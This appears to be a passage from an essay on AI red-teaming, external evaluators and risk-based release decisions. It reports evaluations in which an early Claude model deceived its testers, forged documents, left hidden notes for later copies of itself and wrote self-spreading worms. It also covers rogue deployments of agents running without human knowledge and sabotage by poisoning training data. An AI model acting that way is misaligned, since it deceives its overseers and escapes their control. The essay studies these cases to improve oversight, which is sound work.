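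The procedure might also take two working days, which is too long for a flaw that costs £80 and takes a minute to reverse. A small company would be sensible to keep it for harms that it can't undo or that would cost more than, say, a month's revenue. But the tester has to decide which findings qualify, knowing what two days of delay would cost.

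## What evaluators outside the company should weigh

The virus-design company needed an outsider because its founder could accept a risk that fell mostly on strangers. A few organisations already examine the largest AI developers from outside. Unlike testers on the staff, who can ask the fraud department or the accountants for figures, they see only what the company chooses to show them, which rarely includes the cost of a month's delay. Their readers may also include ministers and members of the public, who count losses differently from the company.

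### Whose costs and whose losses

In the example of the ten "critical" reports, a failure would cost the company $200 million and a delay would cost it $3 million, so it should delay only if the chance of failure was above 1.5 per cent. Suppose the failure would cost everyone, including the company, a total of $2 billion, and the delay would also cost customers $5 million. The threshold for society is then $8 million ÷ $2 billion, or 0.4 per cent. If the true chance of failure is 1 per cent, the company is better off releasing, even though the expected harm to everyone is $20 million and a delay would cost only $8 million.

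Society can also have reason to accept more risk than the company. If customers would lose $47 million by waiting, perhaps because the product helps doctors find tumours, society's threshold for delay rises to 2.5 per cent. At a 2 per cent chance of failure, the company should delay for its own sake, but society would be better off if it released the product now.

An evaluator's estimate of the chance of harm is useful both to readers who favor release and to those who oppose it. An evaluator who writes "safe to release" has decided for them how much risk is acceptable, probably without the figures needed to decide that well.

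Companies used to ask outside testers to report findings, not to give a verdict. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI's staff generally made the first decisions about which risks to examine. OpenAI also chose which version of the model the testers would get and wrote their instructions. The testers recorded prompts, responses and often a risk rating, usually in a set format. They were independent experts, but the company used their reports in its decision much as it would use an internal red team's.

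### AISI reports behaviour and leaves release to others

The British government set up AISI in November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, stated that the institute would not be a regulator and that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system "safe". Developers remain responsible for their release decisions.

AISI's study of simulated supply-chain attacks fits that role. The researchers reported what GPT-6 Astra did in the simulations but did not say whether OpenAI should have released it, or discuss the benefits to users and the cost of stronger safeguards. Individual staff go a little further. Jackson quotes Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, as still finding the behaviour "concerning", partly because the model attacked targets it had described as real. A minister may learn more from that judgement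 than from a success rate, because Kirk has seen many such results.

This restraint suits a government body whose readers have different thresholds, but somebody then has to make the decision AISI leaves open. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for evidence that anybody does. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations. They identified 179 findings of significant risk, and for 154 of them (86 per cent) they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Of a wider set of 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented influence on policy, but only one case involved binding action.

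Companies may have fixed many of these problems without announcing it, and so ignored fewer than 86 per cent of the findings. But the study shows that an outside evaluator usually can't trace a finding the way an employee can. An evaluator who leaves the weighing to others therefore often has to trust that they are doing it.

### METR judges the size of the risk

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, gives an opinion on how large a risk is. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as the model poisoning its successors' training data, and relied on three general claims: the model was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide what it had done in them, and was unlikely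 to have stable dangerous goals.

METR read the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, questioned key employees, and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. It doubted part of the argument because Anthropic's tests looked for bad intentions in the model's written reasoning, and a model might act on bad goals almost automatically, without writing them down. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much with such goals. METR's criticism also improved the report. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and the final version listed three, in part because Anthropic had dealt with some of them.

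METR didn't assess whether the model's benefits justified even a low risk. It also didn't review other dangers, such as help for novices making biological weapons, which were outside the scope of Anthropic's report. A reader who took METR's agreement to mean "Opus 4 is safe" would have misunderstood what METR reviewed.

METR also judges a conclusion separately from the argument for it. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found its evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. An executive who learned only that METR agreed would have missed the warning that Anthropic's method might fail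 on the next model.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* makes the broadest of these judgements, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against attempts to stop it. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

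### More access, less to show

METR's access to internal information has varied, and so has the companies' power over what it publishes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied on a single internal document. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more material.

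| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | What companies could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot | Internal models, their raw reasoning and private information | Redact their own information, or withdraw silently before approving its use | METR lost some supporting details |
| Misalignment review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact it | Anthropic redacted nothing |
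| Research automation assessment | Extensive private data | Redact, though METR could disclose that they had | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The review with the least access was published in full, but the public saw little of the best evidence behind the assessment with the most access. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it.

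Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this kind of trust is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify. Two honest experts could therefore read the same evidence differently. METR acknowledged that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, which is a good reason for more people to see it. Where they can't, the evaluator should publish its final conclusion along with the range of conclusions its staff thought reasonable.

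### Apollo advised against deployment

In May 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, went further than AISI or METR by advising Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, either inside the company or to the public. Apollo's tests gave the model a goal and a situation where deception would help achieve it. The model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms. Apollo advised against deployment even though it thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

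Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May and published the advice in the model's system card. It replied that it had since corrected faults in the early version and that the final model behaved much better.

Apollo knew how the early version behaved when deception was useful. Its advice didn't say how often such situations would arise in ordinary use, what would be lost by a delay, or what result would have changed its mind. The last omission mattered most, because it left readers relying mainly on Anthropic's word that the corrected model was good enough. Releasing that model didn't contradict Apollo's advice, which was about an earlier version.

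Apollo could have made its advice conditional, for instance by advising against deployment until the model deceived its users in fewer than 1 per cent of the same tests when Apollo reran them. Anthropic would still have had to decide whether meeting that condition was worth the delay, but everyone could have seen whether the model met it.

METR's later conclusion about the same family of models is compatible with Apollo's, because Apollo examined whether an unfinished model would deceive people, while METR examined whether the released one could contribute to a catastrophe. A model can lie often and still be too unreliable to do much damage. If both evaluators had given only a recommendation, one against deployment and one in favour, the public would have seen only that the experts disagreed.

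### External review under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to meaningfully judge whether they agree. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases.

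Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and the trust must approve them. The reviewers need incentives to be candid and experience of how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of Anthropic's staff.

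The reviewers see a nearly unredacted report, since Anthropic may remove only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They assess whether the information is adequate and the reasoning sound, say where they disagree, and suggest how the company could reduce the risk. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Their tasks don't specifically include judging whether the benefits justify the risk, although a reviewer may dispute Anthropic's judgment on this, and the policy doesn't commit Anthropic to providing figures on what would be lost through a delay.

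The review may also come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive may already have approved the release. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing reviews before the board and trust consider the report, and may require this later.

Another weakness is that the first condition depends on Anthropic's own conclusion. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If a similar disagreement arose over the threshold that makes a review compulsory, Anthropic's view would prevail unless the trust stepped in.

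The company now goes beyond these rules. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

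Critics doubt that evaluators on these terms are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that other critics object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism. That movement has long worried about AI risk, so this objection suggests a bias towards overstating risk, while ties to the companies suggest the opposite. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it does use model access and computing credits from the companies.

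### Auditors in Gujarat

An experiment with factories in India shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays an auditor. The state of Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit. The plants used to hire and pay the auditors, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes how Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for some plants.

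The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years, while the rest kept the old system. Plants under the new rules no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their measurements were.

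Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59 per cent actually did. They had therefore passed at least 52 of every 59 violators. Many of the false readings lay just below the legal limit.

Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the whole difference. Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

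The regulator had set the limits, so the auditors had nothing to weigh and only had to report whether a plant exceeded them. They failed at even this narrow job when the plant controlled their income, which suggests that asking auditors for a one-sided report doesn't stop them from softening it.

AI evaluators similarly depend on the companies they evaluate, though mostly for access rather than money. METR admits that, to maintain good working relationships, it let companies leave its four-company pilot silently and contested relatively few redactions. In some cases it also held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. These failings are much milder than false readings, and METR has published criticism of Anthropic. The experiment is therefore a good reason to change the incentives, but it isn't evidence that AI evaluators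 are hiding most of what they find.

Parts of the reform would be hard to copy. A technician can repeat a smoke measurement, but there is no agreed instrument for judging an AI model's motives. A second evaluator could still rerun a random tenth of the tests. Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified evaluators, and for some risks there may be only three or four. The researchers changed several rules together, so nobody knows how well random assignment would work without the repeated measurements.

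The plants also had a reason to clean up, because the regulator could fine them or close them down. Few of an AI evaluator's readers have comparable power. The part of the reform that applies best is taking control of the auditor away from the company, and some evaluators want something similar. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки*, evaluators told TechCrunch that legislation should ideally back their access. Otherwise they might end up as contractors working on the companies' terms.

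### Should governments do the weighing?

Jackson, who objected to OpenAI deciding alone about GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that governments should be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. A company that behaves well this year may not next year, and its rivals gain by moving ahead while it waits.

The arithmetic of thresholds supports his view, because a company that considers only its own losses will release some products that do society more harm than good. Making companies pay for the harm would correct this only if they could afford it, and the virus-design company could not. Testers can't correct it either, because nobody has chosen them to decide how much danger strangers should accept. A government has at least some claim to make that decision, and voters can remove it.

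Anthropic partly agrees. It says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, decide which of them must argue that their systems are safe, and judge whether the arguments are adequate. It adds that countries should harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. A company's interest in binding its competitors to rules it already follows doesn't make the argument wrong.

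A reader of Jackson's article objected that only OpenAI can decide, because it created the model. That is a good argument for letting a company cancel its own product, which a public authority wouldn't prevent, but a poor one for letting the company impose a risk on people who never agreed to it.

A better objection is that governments know too little. The US Federal Aviation Administration could have refused to certify Boeing's 737 MAX, but it delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees and didn't fully understand a new flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, killing 346 people. An AI authority that relied on developers for its evidence could make the same mistake, so it would need evaluators whose access the developers couldn't withdraw.

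Officials have incentives too. The public blames a regulator far more for a disaster it allowed than for a useful product it delayed, and the same bias gives a tester's veto a large downside. Requiring the regulator to meet deadlines and publish what users lose from each refusal would help. A government that wants the model for its own army or intelligence services is a harder problem, because it has the same conflict of interest as a product manager. One country also can't stop a release in another, and if anyone can download the model, people in the first country will get it anyway.

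These objections apply most strongly to a government that rules on every product. A narrower authority could set limits in advance for harms that are irreversible and fall mainly on outsiders. It could have independent evaluators test products against those limits and leave companies free to set stricter ones. The tool for designing viruses would need its approval, but the hairdressers' booking chatbot would not.

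## How to notice that warnings are inflated, softened or ignored

Managers depend on what testers tell them, and so would a public authority that set limits for dangerous products. Testers can overstate or understate a risk, and readers can ignore an accurate warning. These failures are easy to confuse. A manager who ships a product despite a "critical" finding may be careless, or may have learned that the red team calls everything critical. A year without alarming reports may mean that the product is safe, or that the testers have stopped writing down bad news.

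### How caution stacks up

A tester can exaggerate a risk without meaning to, by making several cautious assumptions in a row and multiplying the results.

Suppose a red teamer wants to estimate the yearly loss from a flaw that leaks customers' data. The loss is the number of attacks, times the share that succeed, times the cost of each success. Their middle estimates are 100 attacks, 1 per cent and £10,000, which give £10,000 a year. To be safe, they replace each estimate with a value that has only a 5 per cent chance of being too low. If each value is three times the middle estimate, the loss becomes 300 × 3% × £30,000 = £270,000.

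If the three quantities are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, £270,000 has about a 0.2 per cent chance of being too low, compared with 5 per cent for each cautious value. On the logarithmic scale, each cautious value lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. Adding three of them triples the distance, but the standard deviation of the total grows only by a factor of √3. The total therefore lies 1.645 × √3 = 2.85 standard deviations above its middle, near the 99.8th percentile.

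A true 95th percentile for the yearly loss would be about £67,000, and the average is about £20,000. A fix that costs £50,000 a year looks cheap next to £270,000, but on average it doesn't pay for itself.

Stacking inflates the estimate less when the quantities rise and fall together. If they were perfectly linked, £270,000 would be the 95th percentile. The red teamer should therefore mention any common cause, such as a forum post that would attract more attackers and give them a better method.

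Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), described how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) combined cautious assumptions when it estimated cancer risks. Its analysts often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, though few did. To estimate the highest individual risk, they assumed a person spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. They counted benign tumours in laboratory animals as well as malignant ones, and they used data from the most sensitive animals tested. Multiplying five independent factors, each set at twice its expected value, makes the final estimate 32 times too high.

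Exaggeration can reverse the ranking of risks unless analysts exaggerate every risk by the same factor. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, and analysts overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B will then look two and a half times as dangerous as A. Analysts tend to exaggerate uncertain risks the most, because uncertainty leaves them the most room to choose an estimate.

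When the EPA tightened the limit on lead in petrol in 1985, critics objected that the change would increase benzene, which causes cancer. The agency had estimated benzene's risk by extrapolating from workers exposed to more than 1,000 times the usual level, while for lead it had counted only harms documented at or near current levels. Lead still looked much worse, but if the two estimates had been closer, the different methods could have led to the wrong decision. An AI red team could make the same mistake by comparing refund fraud, for which a shop has records, with an attack that nobody has seen.

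Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend averaging the possible risks, weighted by how likely each is to be right. If scientists give a 90 per cent chance to a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10 per cent chance to a risk of 1 in 10,000, the average is 1.9 in 100,000. That is about a fifth of the cautious figure and nearly twice the more likely one. Anyone who considers cancer an especially bad way to die should count each death more heavily, which in the release rule means raising the loss, *L*, and leaving the probability, *p*, unchanged.

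Assessors may also fear blame. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) lists this among the reasons for excess caution at the US drug regulator. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency disputes that risk experts are overcautious. A high estimate may make up for dangers that nobody included. But a red team can list what it didn't test, which is more useful to a reader than secretly raising the estimate of another risk.

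The easiest sign of inflation to spot is the word "conservative" beside every figure in a calculation. The reader should ask for the same calculation with middle estimates. Another sign is an estimate that never falls, even after many new tests find nothing.

### How far to separate the estimate from the decision

The EPA's analysts made part of the agency's decision for it when they chose their assumptions. In a 1983 report known as the Red Book, the US National Research Council had advised agencies to distinguish clearly between risk assessment (estimating the danger) and risk management (deciding what to do about it). It didn't recommend giving the two jobs to separate organisations, since the people doing them need to talk to each other.

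The council returned to the subject in 2009, in the National Academies' *Science and Decisions*. It kept the distinction but wanted assessments to be more useful to the people making decisions. Levy (2009) explains in *An Overview of “Science and Decisions”* that an assessment isn't an end in itself and should help compare the available ways of managing a risk.

For a red team, this means asking the company before the tests start which remedies it is considering. If the online shop might lower its refund limit or add a delivery check, the red team can attack the agent with each change in place and report how much each one helps. The head of customer service still decides which is worth the money. Testers who know the options could favour one of them, which is another reason to finish the estimates before discussing costs.

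### Are aviation and nuclear power too safe?

According to the comment that framed this dispute, people can be too intolerant of risk, for example in aviation and nuclear energy. One way to check is to look at how much regulators spend to save a life. If aircraft were already safer than they should be, we would expect the next safety rule to cost too much for the lives it would save.

*The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, a table of US safety rules, lists the aviation regulator's 1985 rule on cabin fires at about $200,000 per life saved, in 1984 dollars. A rule on car seat belts and other passive restraints cost about $300,000 per life saved. According to *How Much For A Life?*, the aviation regulator has generally considered the economics when it requires safety equipment. These figures count against the comment's claim, though they are old and cover only a few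 rules. Flying has become much safer since then, so the next improvement may cost far more.

The evidence on nuclear power also goes against the claim, but it is weaker. In 1995 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy* valued a life at $3 million when comparing the costs and benefits of safety measures. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and the Value of Life—Revisited* objected that other agencies used $5 million to $9 million, so the commission was rejecting measures that those agencies would have required. The organisation campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, but its argument is easy to follow, because a lower value makes fewer measures worth their cost. However, the commission imposes its basic safety requirements whatever they cost, and those could still be too strict.

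Controlling toxic substances is a better example of expensive caution. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) compared 587 ways of preventing early death. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall but $2.8 million for controlling toxins, about 67 times as much. If analysts had exaggerated the risks of toxins, they would also have exaggerated the number of lives saved, so the true cost per year of life saved would be even higher.

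In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, Heinzerling argues that related work by Tengs and John Graham rests on disputed moral judgements about whose lives are worth saving. Heinzerling also rejects using the data to claim that federal regulation kills 60,000 Americans a year. The gap between the medians is still large enough to suggest that caution about toxins was often poor value for money.

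### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Managers who discount inflated warnings behave like the villagers in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf". Studies conflict on whether people respond the same way to tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms in the United States.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by Simmons and Sutter, compares tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). With other factors held constant, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher where the ratio was one standard deviation higher.

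Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. On average, about 87 per cent of the warnings in participants' counties had been false, but participants guessed 39 per cent, and their guesses were unrelated to their county's actual rate. The actual rate also did not predict whether they had taken protective action after a warning. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted.

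Some of the conflict may come from the methods. A survey relies on people's memories and can't include those who died after ignoring a warning. Nearly a third of the survey participants also lived where every recorded warning had been false, which left less variation to study. The casualty study counted deaths but couldn't show what the victims had thought of the warnings. Lim and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 804 people, in which those living with more false alarms were less likely to act.

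In an experiment at the University of Washington, LeClerc and Joslyn found that false alarms made people less willing to follow weather warnings, PreventionWeb reports. Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as also finding that lowering the false-alarm ratio didn't significantly improve compliance. Including a probability in the warning worked better, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Red teams can easily include probabilities in their own warnings.

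A manager who reads ten red team reports a year probably knows more about how often they are right than a resident knows about tornado warnings. Acting on a report can also cost millions, while sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes. Managers are therefore better able to notice false alarms and have more reason to discount later warnings, so the effect may well be stronger in companies than in these studies.

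A high share of false alarms doesn't prove that warnings are inflated. A tester who accurately reports a 5 per cent chance of serious harm will see no such harm 19 times out of 20. If the company's threshold for a delay is 1.5 per cent, all of those warnings still justified one.

### Israel's devil's advocate

Israel's military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after it failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of 1973. By 2023 the unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024).

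The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the unit's head gave four warnings in the weeks before Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023. He wrote to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, and argued his case at a meeting on 26 September and at another with the head of military intelligence on 27 September. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, partly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations. The accepted view was that Hamas wanted quiet.

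This account comes from a letter he wrote two months after the attack. Its dates and audiences are specific enough for others to check, but the warning it describes was that a confrontation would come soon, not a mass invasion. To judge whether his superiors were unreasonable, we would also need to know how often the unit had predicted attacks that never came, since a unit that always disputes the accepted view will eventually be right.

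But leaders also ignored people whose job wasn't to disagree. Border sentries reported men with maps examining the ground by the fence and digging holes, at first once or twice a week and later every day. In one case, officers told them the men were farmers. When a sergeant in signals intelligence warned that Hamas had practised its attack plan, a lieutenant colonel said it sounded "imaginary". The Jerusalem Post reports that the military's investigations later blamed a general failure to consider that Hamas might attempt a mass invasion.

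Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger devil's advocate unit would have changed the leaders' minds. They also note that some warnings only described what people had seen, while others confidently predicted an invasion, so a senior officer could dismiss each one as weak or alarmist. US intelligence agencies express uncertainty in standard phrases tied to percentages, in which "very likely" means roughly 80 per cent.

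No senior Israeli officer is known to have asked for an analysis of why the accepted view might be wrong until the morning of the attack. In a company, the equivalent warning sign is an executive who has never asked for the case against a launch while the launch could still be changed.

### How testers learn to soften bad news

One senior commander threatened a border sentry with a court martial if she kept talking about "nonsense". A threat like that can also silence everyone who hears about it. Fear may have reached much higher ranks. The brigadier general in charge of intelligence research said he had drafted an urgent warning to the prime minister and obtained permission to send it after a religious holiday, but Hamas attacked on the holiday. Hanauer and Connell infer from his need for permission that officers feared punishment for seeming insubordinate or alarmist.

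Money and deadlines can have a similar effect without any threats. The Gujarat auditors passed most of the factories that broke the pollution limit when those factories were paying them. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers, who had a launch schedule to keep, put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers may have sincerely believed their figure, but pressure often leads people to believe what suits them.

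When several people each soften a warning slightly, the effects multiply, just as they do with cautious assumptions. Suppose a tester thinks that a release has a 6 per cent chance of causing serious harm. The tester, the team leader and the head of department each halve the figure to avoid an argument, and each may think they have only changed the tone. The decision-maker reads 0.75 per cent, which is half the 1.5 per cent threshold, and ships the product.

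Testers can also learn to censor themselves without anyone asking them to. A tester reports a serious flaw, the product manager is angry for a week, and the company launches anyway. Usually nothing goes wrong, because even a risk that justifies a delay is usually unlikely to cause harm on any one launch, so the tester appears to have been mistaken. Next time the tester leaves out a borderline finding, and a year later stops testing the feature that always causes trouble. The reports still describe the tests accurately, but the tests now avoid the worst problems.

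If testers are softening their warnings, the attack log will contain few attempts on the features that matter most to the launch. A reader can also ask testers in private what worries them. If they describe worse problems than they put in their reports, they are softening the reports.

### Records that tell the failures apart

Four records, kept for a year or more, help distinguish the three failures.

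| Record | Inflated warnings | Softened warnings | Ignored warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts compared with outcomes | Harm happens less often than forecast | Harm happens more often than forecast | Forecasts may be accurate |
| Overruled findings, with reasons | Reasons cite evidence that the estimate was too high | Few overrulings, because little reaches the manager | Many overrulings with no figures |
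| Changes to findings before delivery | Ratings rise without new evidence | Ratings fall, mostly just before launches | Few changes |
| Incidents compared with earlier reports | Many predicted incidents never happen | Incidents appear in logs or drafts but not in reports | Incidents appear in reports that managers received |

A forecast needs a probability, a date and an event that anyone can recognise, such as "a 20 per cent chance that customers use this trick within 90 days if we release without a fix". If a team makes 50 separate forecasts of 20 per cent, about ten of the events should happen. If only two do, the team is exaggerating, and if 20 do, it is understating. If the forecasts were accurate, two or fewer events would happen only about once in a thousand times, and so would 20 or more.

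The condition "without a fix" matters because a good warning often prevents the harm it predicts. If the company fixes the flaw, it should leave that forecast out of the score so that it doesn't penalize testers for a useful warning.

Getting the average right isn't enough, as in the example of the ten "critical" reports. Suppose 10 of 100 flaws lead to incidents. One tester gives every flaw a 10 per cent chance. Another gives 20 flaws a 40 per cent chance and the other 80 a 2.5 per cent chance, and incidents follow from eight of the 20 and two of the 80. Both testers are right on average, but the second has a better Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. The score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, with an incident counted as 1 and no incident as 0. Lower is better, and the first tester scores 0.09 and the second 0.0675.

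If managers overrule 30 warnings that each carry a 5 per cent chance of harm, there is a 21 per cent chance that no harm follows. A year without harm therefore doesn't show that the managers were right. Their written reasons are better evidence of whether they judged the warnings well.

To record downgrades, the company has to keep the first draft of each finding and the name of whoever asked for a change. A second reviewer often has good reason to lower the first rating, so a downgrade isn't suspicious by itself. But if reviewers lower most ratings in the two weeks before a launch and few at other times, the launch is probably influencing them.

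After an incident, an investigator should search the delivered reports, then the drafts, then the attack log. Finding a warning in a delivered report suggests that managers ignored it or accepted the risk, while finding it only in a draft suggests that someone softened the report. If the log shows no relevant attempts, the team never tested for the problem, and the investigator should find out why. The investigator should also count similar warnings that came to nothing, because almost any organisation can look back after an incident and find a memo that predicted it.

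### Why rare disasters make scoring slow

These methods work best for harms that happen often. Suppose a red team estimates that each release has a 5 per cent chance of causing serious harm. It would take about 60 releases without serious harm to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the estimate was too high. At ten releases a year, that would take about six years, or about 60 years if the estimate were 0.5 per cent. The testers, models and attackers would have changed long before then.

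A single disaster can expose a very bad estimate, but only after the harm is done. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, killing all seven people aboard. NASA's managers had put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, which would make the chance of a loss within 25 flights about 1 in 4,000. The engineers' figure of 1 in 100 would make it 22 per cent. But the accident couldn't show whether the true risk was closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 30.

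A company can learn sooner whether its red team's warnings are accurate by scoring forecasts about the steps that would lead to a disaster. The red team might forecast a 30 per cent chance that somebody posts a working version of a trick within a month, or a 70 per cent chance that the account checks stop at least half of a set of scripted claims. The company can check both forecasts within weeks.

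A red team can estimate the chance of each step in a disaster accurately and still misjudge the chance of the disaster if it treats linked steps as independent. Two filters that each miss 1 per cent of attacks would together miss 1 in 10,000 if their failures were unrelated, but 1 in 100 if both missed the same attacks. The red team can measure the overlap by sending the attacks that got past the first filter to the second.
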